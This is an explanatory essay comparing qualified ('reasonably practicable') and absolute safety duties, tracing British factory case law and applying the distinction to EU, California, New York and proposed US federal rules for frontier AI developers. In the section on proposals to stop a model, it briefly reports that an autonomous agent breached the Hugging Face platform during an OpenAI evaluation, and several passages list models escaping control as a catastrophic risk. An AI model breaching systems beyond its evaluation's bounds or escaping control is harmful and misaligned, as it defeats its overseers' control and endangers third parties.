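# Feasibility-qualified versus absolute safety requirements for AI developers

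## Two kinds of safety duty and where they part

Safety law imposes two basic kinds of duty. A qualified duty requires a person or company to reduce a risk only as far as is feasible, practicable or reasonable. An absolute duty requires a stated result even if the person or company cannot achieve it, so anyone who falls short either breaks the law or has to stop the activity. Factory law has contained both for more than a century, and legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) developers now face the same choice. They can require a developer to make its model as safe as practicable, or they can set a limit and require the developer to withhold the model if the model cannot meet it.

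British workplace law provides an example of the qualified kind. Employers must generally do what is "reasonably practicable" to protect people from harm. Phrases like this, which limit how much a duty requires, are feasibility qualifiers. Under this test, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates the test for its own staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* (the letters stand for "as low as reasonably practicable"). In its example, an employer need not spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but should spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, and HSE is now reviewing the guidelines it gave its inspectors on the test in 2001.

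A case about a grinding wheel illustrates the absolute kind of duty. A maintenance fitter named Frost touched the wheel with his thumb where its hood left the stone exposed. The Factories Act 1937 required his employer to fence dangerous machinery. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), the employer argued that it had to fence the wheel only so far as the wheel stayed usable. Frost won, even though a fully fenced wheel cannot grind. The law report of the House of Lords' *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955) carries the catchwords "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable". Parliament has since replaced the statute, and the modern rule on machine guards differs in some respects.

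Other safety rules still use absolute wording. HSE's *The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989* (2015) explains that where a regulation lacks the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", employers must meet it "regardless of cost or any other consideration". An absolute duty can still allow some risk. Solicitors Journal's *Reasonable practicability* reports that the European Commission, when it argued before the EU's court that employers' general safety duty was absolute, accepted that employers did not have to provide a workplace free of all risk. Lawyers also use the word "absolute" inconsistently. The Court of Appeal's *Whitehead v Trustees of the Chatsworth Settlement* (2012) records that one judge kept it for failures that no amount of care could have prevented, while another used "strict" and "absolute" interchangeably. A comparison of AI rules only needs to establish whether being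 unable to comply excuses a developer.

### The terms as they apply to AI

In AI, the duty usually falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use. The duty concerns severe harms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, and argue that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

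A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen or security that stops thieves from copying the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) takes the term from international safety standards. HSE tells its staff that the only way to eliminate the risk of an activity entirely is to stop the activity. Every safety duty short of a ban must therefore set, explicitly or implicitly, an acceptable level of residual risk.

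A safety duty can set a fixed threshold, which is a level of risk, capability or protection, chosen in advance, that a party must meet or must not exceed. Other industries use numerical thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that in United States aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year.

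AI developers have mostly set a different kind of threshold, the capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stated safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon must have particular filters and security before anyone outside the company can use it. Developers set out these thresholds in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published such a framework in 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which mapped specific capabilities to specific safety measures.

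### When the best is not enough

Qualified and absolute duties often lead to the same decision about releasing a model. If the best feasible safeguards bring the risk down to the threshold, the developer can install them and release the model under either duty. The duties differ when the best feasible safeguards leave the risk above the threshold. The absolute duty then forbids release, while the qualified duty permits it because the developer has done all that the qualified duty required.

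Judges noticed this long ago in cases about the duty to "securely fence" dangerous factory machines. The High Court of Australia's *Dunlop Rubber Australia Limited v Buckley* (1952) traces the argument through two countries and several decades. In 1919 an English judge, Mr Justice Salter, held that if a machine could not be both securely fenced and commercially or mechanically useful, the statute "in effect prohibits its use". In 1940 the Lord Chancellor, Viscount Simon, set out a rival reading, under which a machine was securely fenced if the fence protected the worker as far as practicable while still allowing the machine to be used. He declined to choose between the two readings, observing that the stricter one might outlaw circular saws, even modern ones with the best known safety devices. He did not want to settle a point so important to British industry in wartime unless he had to.

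The Chief Justice of New South Wales then adopted the lenient reading for his own state's statute. In response, the state's parliament amended the statute in 1946 to make the duty absolute, and the High Court thought that the impracticability of a guard was probably no defence after that. British courts had by then reached much the same conclusion. For a generation, the same phrase could be read as imposing either kind of duty, and the difference became apparent only when someone asked about a machine that could not be both safe and useful.

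An invented example shows the same split in numbers. Suppose a law sets the threshold at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model causes a mass-casualty event. Its developer can buy either of two packages of safeguards. Package A costs $10 million and brings the chance down to 1 in 1,000. Package B costs $100 million and brings it down to 1 in 5,000. Nothing available reaches the threshold. (Real estimates have nothing like this precision; Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable".)

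| Invented case | Yearly risk that remains | Absolute duty to meet 1 in 10,000 | Duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with package A | 1 in 1,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden, because B is available |
| Release with package B | 1 in 5,000 | Forbidden | Permitted |

Under the absolute duty, the developer must withhold the model because Package B leaves twice the permitted risk. This applies even though the developer has spent $100 million and no rival could have done better. The developer can wait for better safeguards, fund research that might produce them, or build a less dangerous model.

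Under a duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible", the developer must buy package B and may then release the model at a risk of 1 in 5,000. Releasing it with package A would breach the duty, and the $90 million saved would be no defence, because the qualifier concerns only technical possibility. A qualifier that took cost into account could allow that defence. But the duty does not prevent release at 1 in 5,000, and it would not prevent release at 1 in 50 if that were the lowest risk anyone could achieve.

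If someone invents package C, which reaches 1 in 10,000, both duties require it and the disagreement disappears. A milder disagreement returns if package D reaches 1 in 20,000. Both duties would then allow release, but the absolute duty requires no improvement beyond its fixed threshold, so a developer under it could stop at C, while a developer under the qualified duty would have to adopt D.

The arrival of package C also shows that a qualified duty becomes stricter only as technology improves. *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd* (2010), a short blog note on a 1953 English case about factory dust, describes an employer who installed an extractor as soon as anyone thought of it. The Court of Appeal did not hold the employer liable for the period before the installation, because a measure is "practicable" only once people in the industry know of it. Workers breathed the dust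 during that period, and a legislator who prefers an absolute duty for AI is concerned about harm in similar periods.

### Four questions that sort a real rule

Few real rules are labeled as one kind or the other, and many mix the two. Four questions help classify them: what the rule measures, whether cost counts, who judges what is feasible, and what happens when the best feasible measures are not enough.

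What a rule measures can matter more than how strictly it is worded. AI rules can refer to the risk itself, to a model's capabilities, or to the computing power used to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider risk the right quantity in principle but the hardest to estimate. Capabilities are easier to test but only indirectly related to harm. Computing power is easy to measure and forecast, but it is such a rough proxy that they would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny. An absolute duty can also apply to something other than danger. One of the British electrical regulations requires, without any qualifier, that protective equipment be suitable, maintained and properly used, and HSE points out that the regulation does not refer to injury or the risk of injury. Similarly, an absolute legal duty on an AI developer to publish a document could leave the risk from its model unchanged.

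An absolute duty is limited by the test that triggers it, as the Australian rubber mill case shows. Buckley's hand went between two steel rollers, and other workers had described several similar accidents and near misses over the years, including one in which a man lost a finger. The duty to fence was by then absolute, but it applied only to "dangerous" parts of a machine. The jury found for the employer on that point, and a majority of the High Court of Australia let the verdict stand. A capability threshold is also a trigger, and a developer who concludes that its model falls below the threshold does not have to apply the safeguards.

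HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* distinguishes three legal tests, "absolute", "practicable" and "reasonably practicable", and the last two differ mainly over cost. On the reading in the note on *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd*, a measure is practicable if people can carry it out with known means, probably whatever the expense, while "reasonably" allows expense to be considered. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino read as leaving no room for cost. They thought this unworkable and pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same reading of the same words and the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where a manufacturer could stop. Any duty that excludes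 cost and sets no threshold raises this difficulty, because there is nearly always something more that somebody could do.

When feasibility is decided matters as much as who decides it. A regulator can decide in advance for a whole industry. HSE mostly does this by agreeing on "good practice" with employers, trade unions and others, then expecting firms to follow it or show that their own measures work at least as well. The alternative is to judge one firm on its own facts, often after something has gone wrong. In the Court of Appeal case, a gamekeeper climbed a wall with a loaded shotgun open over his arm. The wall crumbled, the gun closed and went off, and he was hit in the calf. The courts then had to decide what his employer could reasonably have done about the risk. The employer had to prove either that it could not reasonably have prevented the risk or that it had controlled the risk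 adequately. This gave the gamekeeper more protection than the same wording would have given him if he had borne the burden of proof.

New technology tends to require the second approach because it has no settled practice to copy. HSE tells its staff to follow existing good practice as far as it goes in such cases, then compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. It also warns them that a high standard does not bind everyone just because a few firms have adopted it. In the invented example, one developer's purchase of package B would not oblige its competitors to buy it too, at least until a regulator had recognised B as good practice.

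The last question decided the invented example, and real rules allow more answers to it than "release" and "do not release". Some include a fallback duty. The British regulations on hazardous substances that the Court of Appeal discussed required employers to prevent exposure or, where that was not reasonably practicable, to control it adequately. The court had earlier held that adequacy depended only on the substance and the exposure, not on what was reasonable. An employer who could not reasonably prevent exposure therefore still had an absolute duty to control it adequately. Other rules limit an absolute duty through a separate provision. HSE notes that even the unqualified electrical regulations are subject to a defence, which is in a separate regulation near the end of the set, so someone who read only the duty would think it stricter than it is.

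## What AI laws and bills require of developers

The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York, and the leading bills in the US Congress, use words such as "acceptable" and "reasonable", or bind the developer to limits that it wrote itself. None of them sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must withhold its model. How strict each text is therefore depends on who applies its wording to a particular model, and on what that person can do when the model falls short.

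### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its most detailed duty to reduce risk covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, scoring credit or policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. A model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, and a separate article covers frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text of the high-risk duty with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

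Paragraph 5 of the article contains two tests. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must adopt measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. In choosing those measures, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that use the system.

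The tests apply together. Suppose a company has made its hiring software as accurate as known techniques allow, but the software still rejects qualified disabled applicants far too often. The company has met the feasibility test but failed the acceptability test, and it may not sell the software because Paragraph 5 makes no exception for a company that has done its best. If the error rate is already tolerable when someone invents a better technique, the software passes the acceptability test, but the feasibility test is still a reason to adopt the technique. On paper, Article 9 combines an absolute duty to reach an acceptable level of risk with a qualified duty to go further.

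Other paragraphs of Article 9 loosen that structure. Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that no reasonable measure could reduce, so that risk would not count toward the residual risk that must be judged acceptable. An absolute duty matters most for exactly those risks. A court might avoid this result by reading "residual risk" broadly, but a provider could still argue for the literal reading. A provider could also argue from paragraph 4 that an enormously expensive safeguard is not required, because although "technically feasible" leaves out cost, paragraph 4 calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

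Article 9 also does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. For most of the listed uses, the Act lets the provider check its own compliance before sale, so the provider judges first and a national authority may disagree later. Paragraph 8 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it gives no figures. The provider will choose them unless a technical standard does.

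The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the acceptability test, but its feasibility test was different. It called for reducing risks "as far as possible", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought unworkable. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible", and the final Act kept those words almost unchanged. Under the new wording, technical limits can excuse a provider, but it is unclear whether budget limits can too.

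No provider has yet had to defend a product under either test. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate has no feasibility qualifier, but it also sets no level to which a risk must be reduced, so a company that has halved a risk and one that has almost removed it could both claim to have mitigated it.

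The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with Article 55. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then rely on it to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must write down in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It must define risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and include a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

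This duty is absolute in form, because a signatory cannot excuse itself by saying that no better safeguard exists. But the signatory writes the criteria. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and can challenge weak criteria, so the level of protection depends on how demanding the company's tiers are and how firmly the office challenges them. Some companies, including Meta, have not signed the code. Meta is therefore bound by Article 55 but not by the code's rule against proceeding.

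### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms such as mass-casualty attacks. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. A developer meets the reasonable care standard by doing what a careful developer would do in its place. The ban depended on the remaining risk, so a developer that took every sensible precaution could still have had to withhold its model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected, among other things, that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

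A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which contains neither rule. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

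SB 53 thus makes a developer's promises enforceable without setting their content. If a framework commits the developer to withhold any model above a certain capability threshold until particular safeguards are working, releasing the model without them breaks the law, however hard the safeguards were to build. If the developer promises only to take reasonable steps, its duty is qualified. The developer may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so it can lawfully drop a commitment that has become too difficult instead of breaking it.

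New York ended up with nearly the same requirements as California. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both legislatures had passed a rule that could have stopped even a careful developer from releasing a dangerous model, but neither governor accepted it.

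### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies.

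The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, a requirement that closely follows California's approach and wording. The framework must identify the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", so the developer again chooses them. The bill adds two checks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and an outside auditor would report each year on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. A breach could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

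One of the bill's strictest duties is a disclosure requirement with no feasibility qualifier. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement that gives the developer's address, major owners and contacts.

#### Benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act requires more than the framework from "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must also hire a federally licensed independent verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when it is adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

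A catastrophic risk, in turn, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but not for its probability, and only the word "material" excludes remote possibilities.

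Balancing benefit against risk differs from both a fixed threshold and an ordinary qualified duty, as the hypothetical developer from the previous section shows. Package A left a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and the more expensive package B left 1 in 5,000. Suppose the disaster would do $100 billion of harm and the model brings $1 billion of benefits a year. The expected yearly loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is then $100 million with A and $20 million with B. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, but it is the simplest way to combine the probability and size of a harm. The benefits exceed the loss either way, so package A is already "acceptable", whereas a duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible would have required B.

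If the benefits are instead $15 million a year, the developer now fails the test even with package B, the best protection available, because the remaining risk is still greater than the benefits. The standard can therefore be looser or tighter than a qualified duty, depending on how valuable the model is. This favours the most capable models, which have the largest expected benefits and may also be the most dangerous. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or whether they include the developer's own profits.

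Several parties would share the power to define acceptable risk. Congress would set the balancing test. An applicant for a verifier's licence would submit a plan containing its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The under secretary would grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses meet the acceptable level of risk. The verifier would then apply the plan to the developer and report at least every six months. Because verifiers propose their own methods, two verifiers could reach different conclusions about similar models, although the under secretary must set minimum requirements for all assessments. Later sections discuss the objection that developers choose and pay their verifiers.

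#### What follows a bad assessment

A verifier that finds a weakness must recommend a remedy. The developer then has 14 days to describe the actions it has taken or plans to take. The verifier gives its opinion of those actions within another week. The developer must send the main findings to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

As drafted, the FRONTIER Act sets a substantive standard but mostly enforces disclosure about it. The bill lists the breaches of this procedure that carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. They include failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, failing to file a response and misrepresenting the facts, but not leaving the risk at an unacceptable level or declining to carry out a recommendation. Another clause appears to provide for developers who decline. It lets a verifier keep its licence when a client's model falls short,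 if the verifier recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. Regulations might close the gap in penalties, because they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing verifiers.

#### Emergency orders

The bill separately allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds an unacceptable and imminent risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

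The secretary would usually issue a provisional order first and then a final one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. Within the first 10 days of the order, the developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

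This is the closest the FRONTIER Act comes to an absolute duty. The secretary may issue an order even if no correction would remove the danger, though the order must describe such a correction if one exists. A developer could not keep its model running by proving that it had already installed every known safeguard. The definition of imminent catastrophic risk also does not consider the model's benefits, so a valuable model has no special protection at this stage.

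How often the power would apply depends on a loosely drafted definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk requires only a material chance of mass harm. On a literal reading, the definition covers any model that carries such a chance today, even if nobody expects an accident soon. The ordinary meaning of "imminent" would cover far fewer cases. The courts would have to choose between these readings. Only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., could hear a challenge to a final order, and they could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

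The bill also once uses the phrase "maximum extent practicable", which is the standard for pollution from American city storm drains. In the bill, the phrase governs how much of the secretary's reporting to Congress about emergency orders must be unclassified, and it imposes no safety duty.

### Proposals to stop a model

In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was lobbying for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which summarises that report, the government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack, or a developer's loss of control over its model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out proposals the company had put to federal and state lawmakers since June.

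Anthropic's version uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act but gives the decision to a judge. An outside evaluator would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department to an approaching catastrophe. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. Under the House bill, the secretary decides and the developer goes to court afterwards. Both tests are absolute in that they depend on the danger rather than on the developer's effort. Anthropic's version would probably be harder to use quickly, since the government would first have to persuade a judge. Under either text, the federal government could stop a model on these grounds only through the procedure that text sets out.

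Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), under which the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the department could order them to shut those systems down. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

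The Kill Switch Act might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but this one began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even a strict duty applies only to the situations it defines, as with the duty covering "dangerous" parts of the Australian rubber mill.

### The Senate's duty of care

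Senate negotiators spent September on a more traditional bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the talks. They published no text, so the proposal is known only through people close to the negotiations. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that companies would have to demonstrate "reasonable precautions" against harm, and that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof.

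A duty to take reasonable precautions is a qualified duty that probably takes cost into account. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would also have to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks", which again describes an aim rather than a result. But the bill's negotiators were also considering letting the government block the release of models judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Together, the two parts would resemble California's vetoed SB 1047, which combined a duty to take care with a power to stop models that remained unsafe despite that care. The protection this power gave would depend on the meaning of "unsafe", and the extent of the power was still under discussion.

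The talks were already in trouble when those details came out. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the senators differed over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called it unclear whether a bill would even appear before the November election. In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

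### After the November election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. That delayed Senate work on the duty of care until the new year. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz as hoping in November for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress". A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, promised comprehensive AI legislation.

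The FRONTIER Act had made little progress either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor, and LegiScan's record from that month shows the bill still before the Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her co-author Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

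The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which would put much of the California and New York laws in doubt. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a version that would let stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. They mention no change to the test of acceptable risk.

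Some Republicans wanted to act before their party lost control of the House. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November, reports that Obernolte hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. That bill may not be the FRONTIER Act, because it would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. The chances of a reintroduced bill are hard to judge. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for frontier safety rules in both parties but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

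### The texts compared

| Text | What it measures | Does the cost of safeguards count? | Who judges | If the best measures are not enough | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk of a high-risk system | Not under "technically feasible", but perhaps under "appropriate balance" | Usually the provider, then authorities | No sale, unless the risk falls outside the article | Duties start in December 2027 |
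| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Systemic risk, mainly through capability tiers | Unspecified | The signatory, then the AI Office | A signatory must restrict or withhold the model | In force; the code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Depends on the framework | The developer sets limits; the attorney general enforces them | Depends on the framework | In force |
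| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Depends on the framework | The developer sets limits; the state enforces them | Depends on the framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Benefits against catastrophic risk | No | A licensed verifier | The verifier reports the failure; no automatic stop | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
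| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | No | The Secretary of Commerce, then the courts | The secretary may suspend the model | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured | Not in the reported test | A federal judge | The judge may halt the release | Draft reported in October |
| Senate duty of care | Whether precautions are reasonable | Probably | Undecided; perhaps the commerce secretary | The government might block the release | No published text; talks stalled in September |

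## The case for requiring what is practicable

Legislators have principled reasons to qualify a safety duty in an AI law with words such as "reasonable" and "feasible", though such words can also be there because companies lobbied for them. The oldest reason is that nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible. Punishing a developer for failing to install a safeguard that nobody has invented will not produce the safeguard.

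On its own, this argument proves little about AI, because a developer that cannot make a model safe enough can nearly always comply with an absolute duty by keeping it off the market, just as Frost's employer could have stopped using the grinding wheel. Compliance becomes impossible mainly after release. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so if researchers later found that the risk exceeded a fixed threshold, the developer could not bring it back down.

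The main objection to an absolute duty before release is that society loses the benefits of any model it forbids. The Lord Chancellor had this kind of loss in mind in 1940, when he worried about outlawing circular saws. Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise a similar concern about AI that improves medical triage or reduces bias in lending. Such systems may carry some of the highest risks because people use them where the stakes are high, but keeping them out of use leaves patients and borrowers with the errors of the existing system. The argument is weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since many of the people it endangers would gain little from it.

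A qualified duty can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer that brings in a new kind of machine owes this duty from the first day, even if Parliament never considered such a machine. A capability threshold, by contrast, covers only the abilities it specifies. If a developer has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its model turns out to be unusually good at defrauding elderly people, a general duty to take practicable precautions still applies even though none of the thresholds do.

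Legislators may never agree on a numerical limit for some harms. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks but sets no such limit for either. He also illustrates how a qualified duty tightens as technology improves. A provider may be able to justify some remaining bias in its system, but only until somebody establishes a technique for removing it.

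### What a British employer has to prove

The 1949 judgment behind the British test, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, arose from a claim by a miner's widow. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short case summary, describes this as an absolute duty with a single defence, which was for the owner to prove that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

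A summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* quotes Lord Justice Asquith on what the owner had to prove. The owner had to make "a computation" that weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The defence succeeded only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, the risk being "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". HSE also quotes to its staff a remark that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. An employer must therefore adopt a safety measure even when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

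Section 40 of the 1974 Act applies the same burden of proof in criminal cases. An employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. UKOPA (2019), an association of British pipeline operators, describes guidance in which Ireland's energy regulator starts from the same point. The British government has said that the assessment of what is reasonably practicable ignores the employer's finances, so a struggling firm cannot argue that it was unable to afford a safeguard. If legislators applied this rule to AI, a start-up would need the same safeguards as a trillion-dollar company for an equally dangerous model.

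The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is for AI. One expert might tell a court that a further safeguard would have prevented a great deal of harm relative to its cost, while another says it would have prevented very little. If the court could not choose between them, the developer would be acquitted if the prosecutor had to prove that the safeguard was reasonably practicable, but convicted under a rule like section 40, which requires the defendant to prove that it was not. The Senate negotiators' proposal came close to such a rule, since it would have required companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions.

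Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish solicitors, says the defence "is hardly ever effective for employers" in prosecutions under the general duty. If he is right, the British duty is much closer to an absolute one in court than its wording suggests. But he cites only one case, and prosecutions are a small part of enforcement. Stewart reports that HSE staff were more concerned about the countless decisions that inspectors make every day without going to court. An employer can avoid court by persuading an inspector that a safeguard would cost too much.

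### The arithmetic of gross disproportion

HSE's method for the computation is in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which it wrote for inspectors rather than ordinary employers. A draft of the checklist, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), states the test in one line. An employer divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent, and may leave the measure out if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor", which is always greater than 1.

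No authority has fixed the factor. According to HSE guidance reproduced in UKOPA (2025), the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either and tells staff to judge case by case. Its nuclear inspectors start with figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

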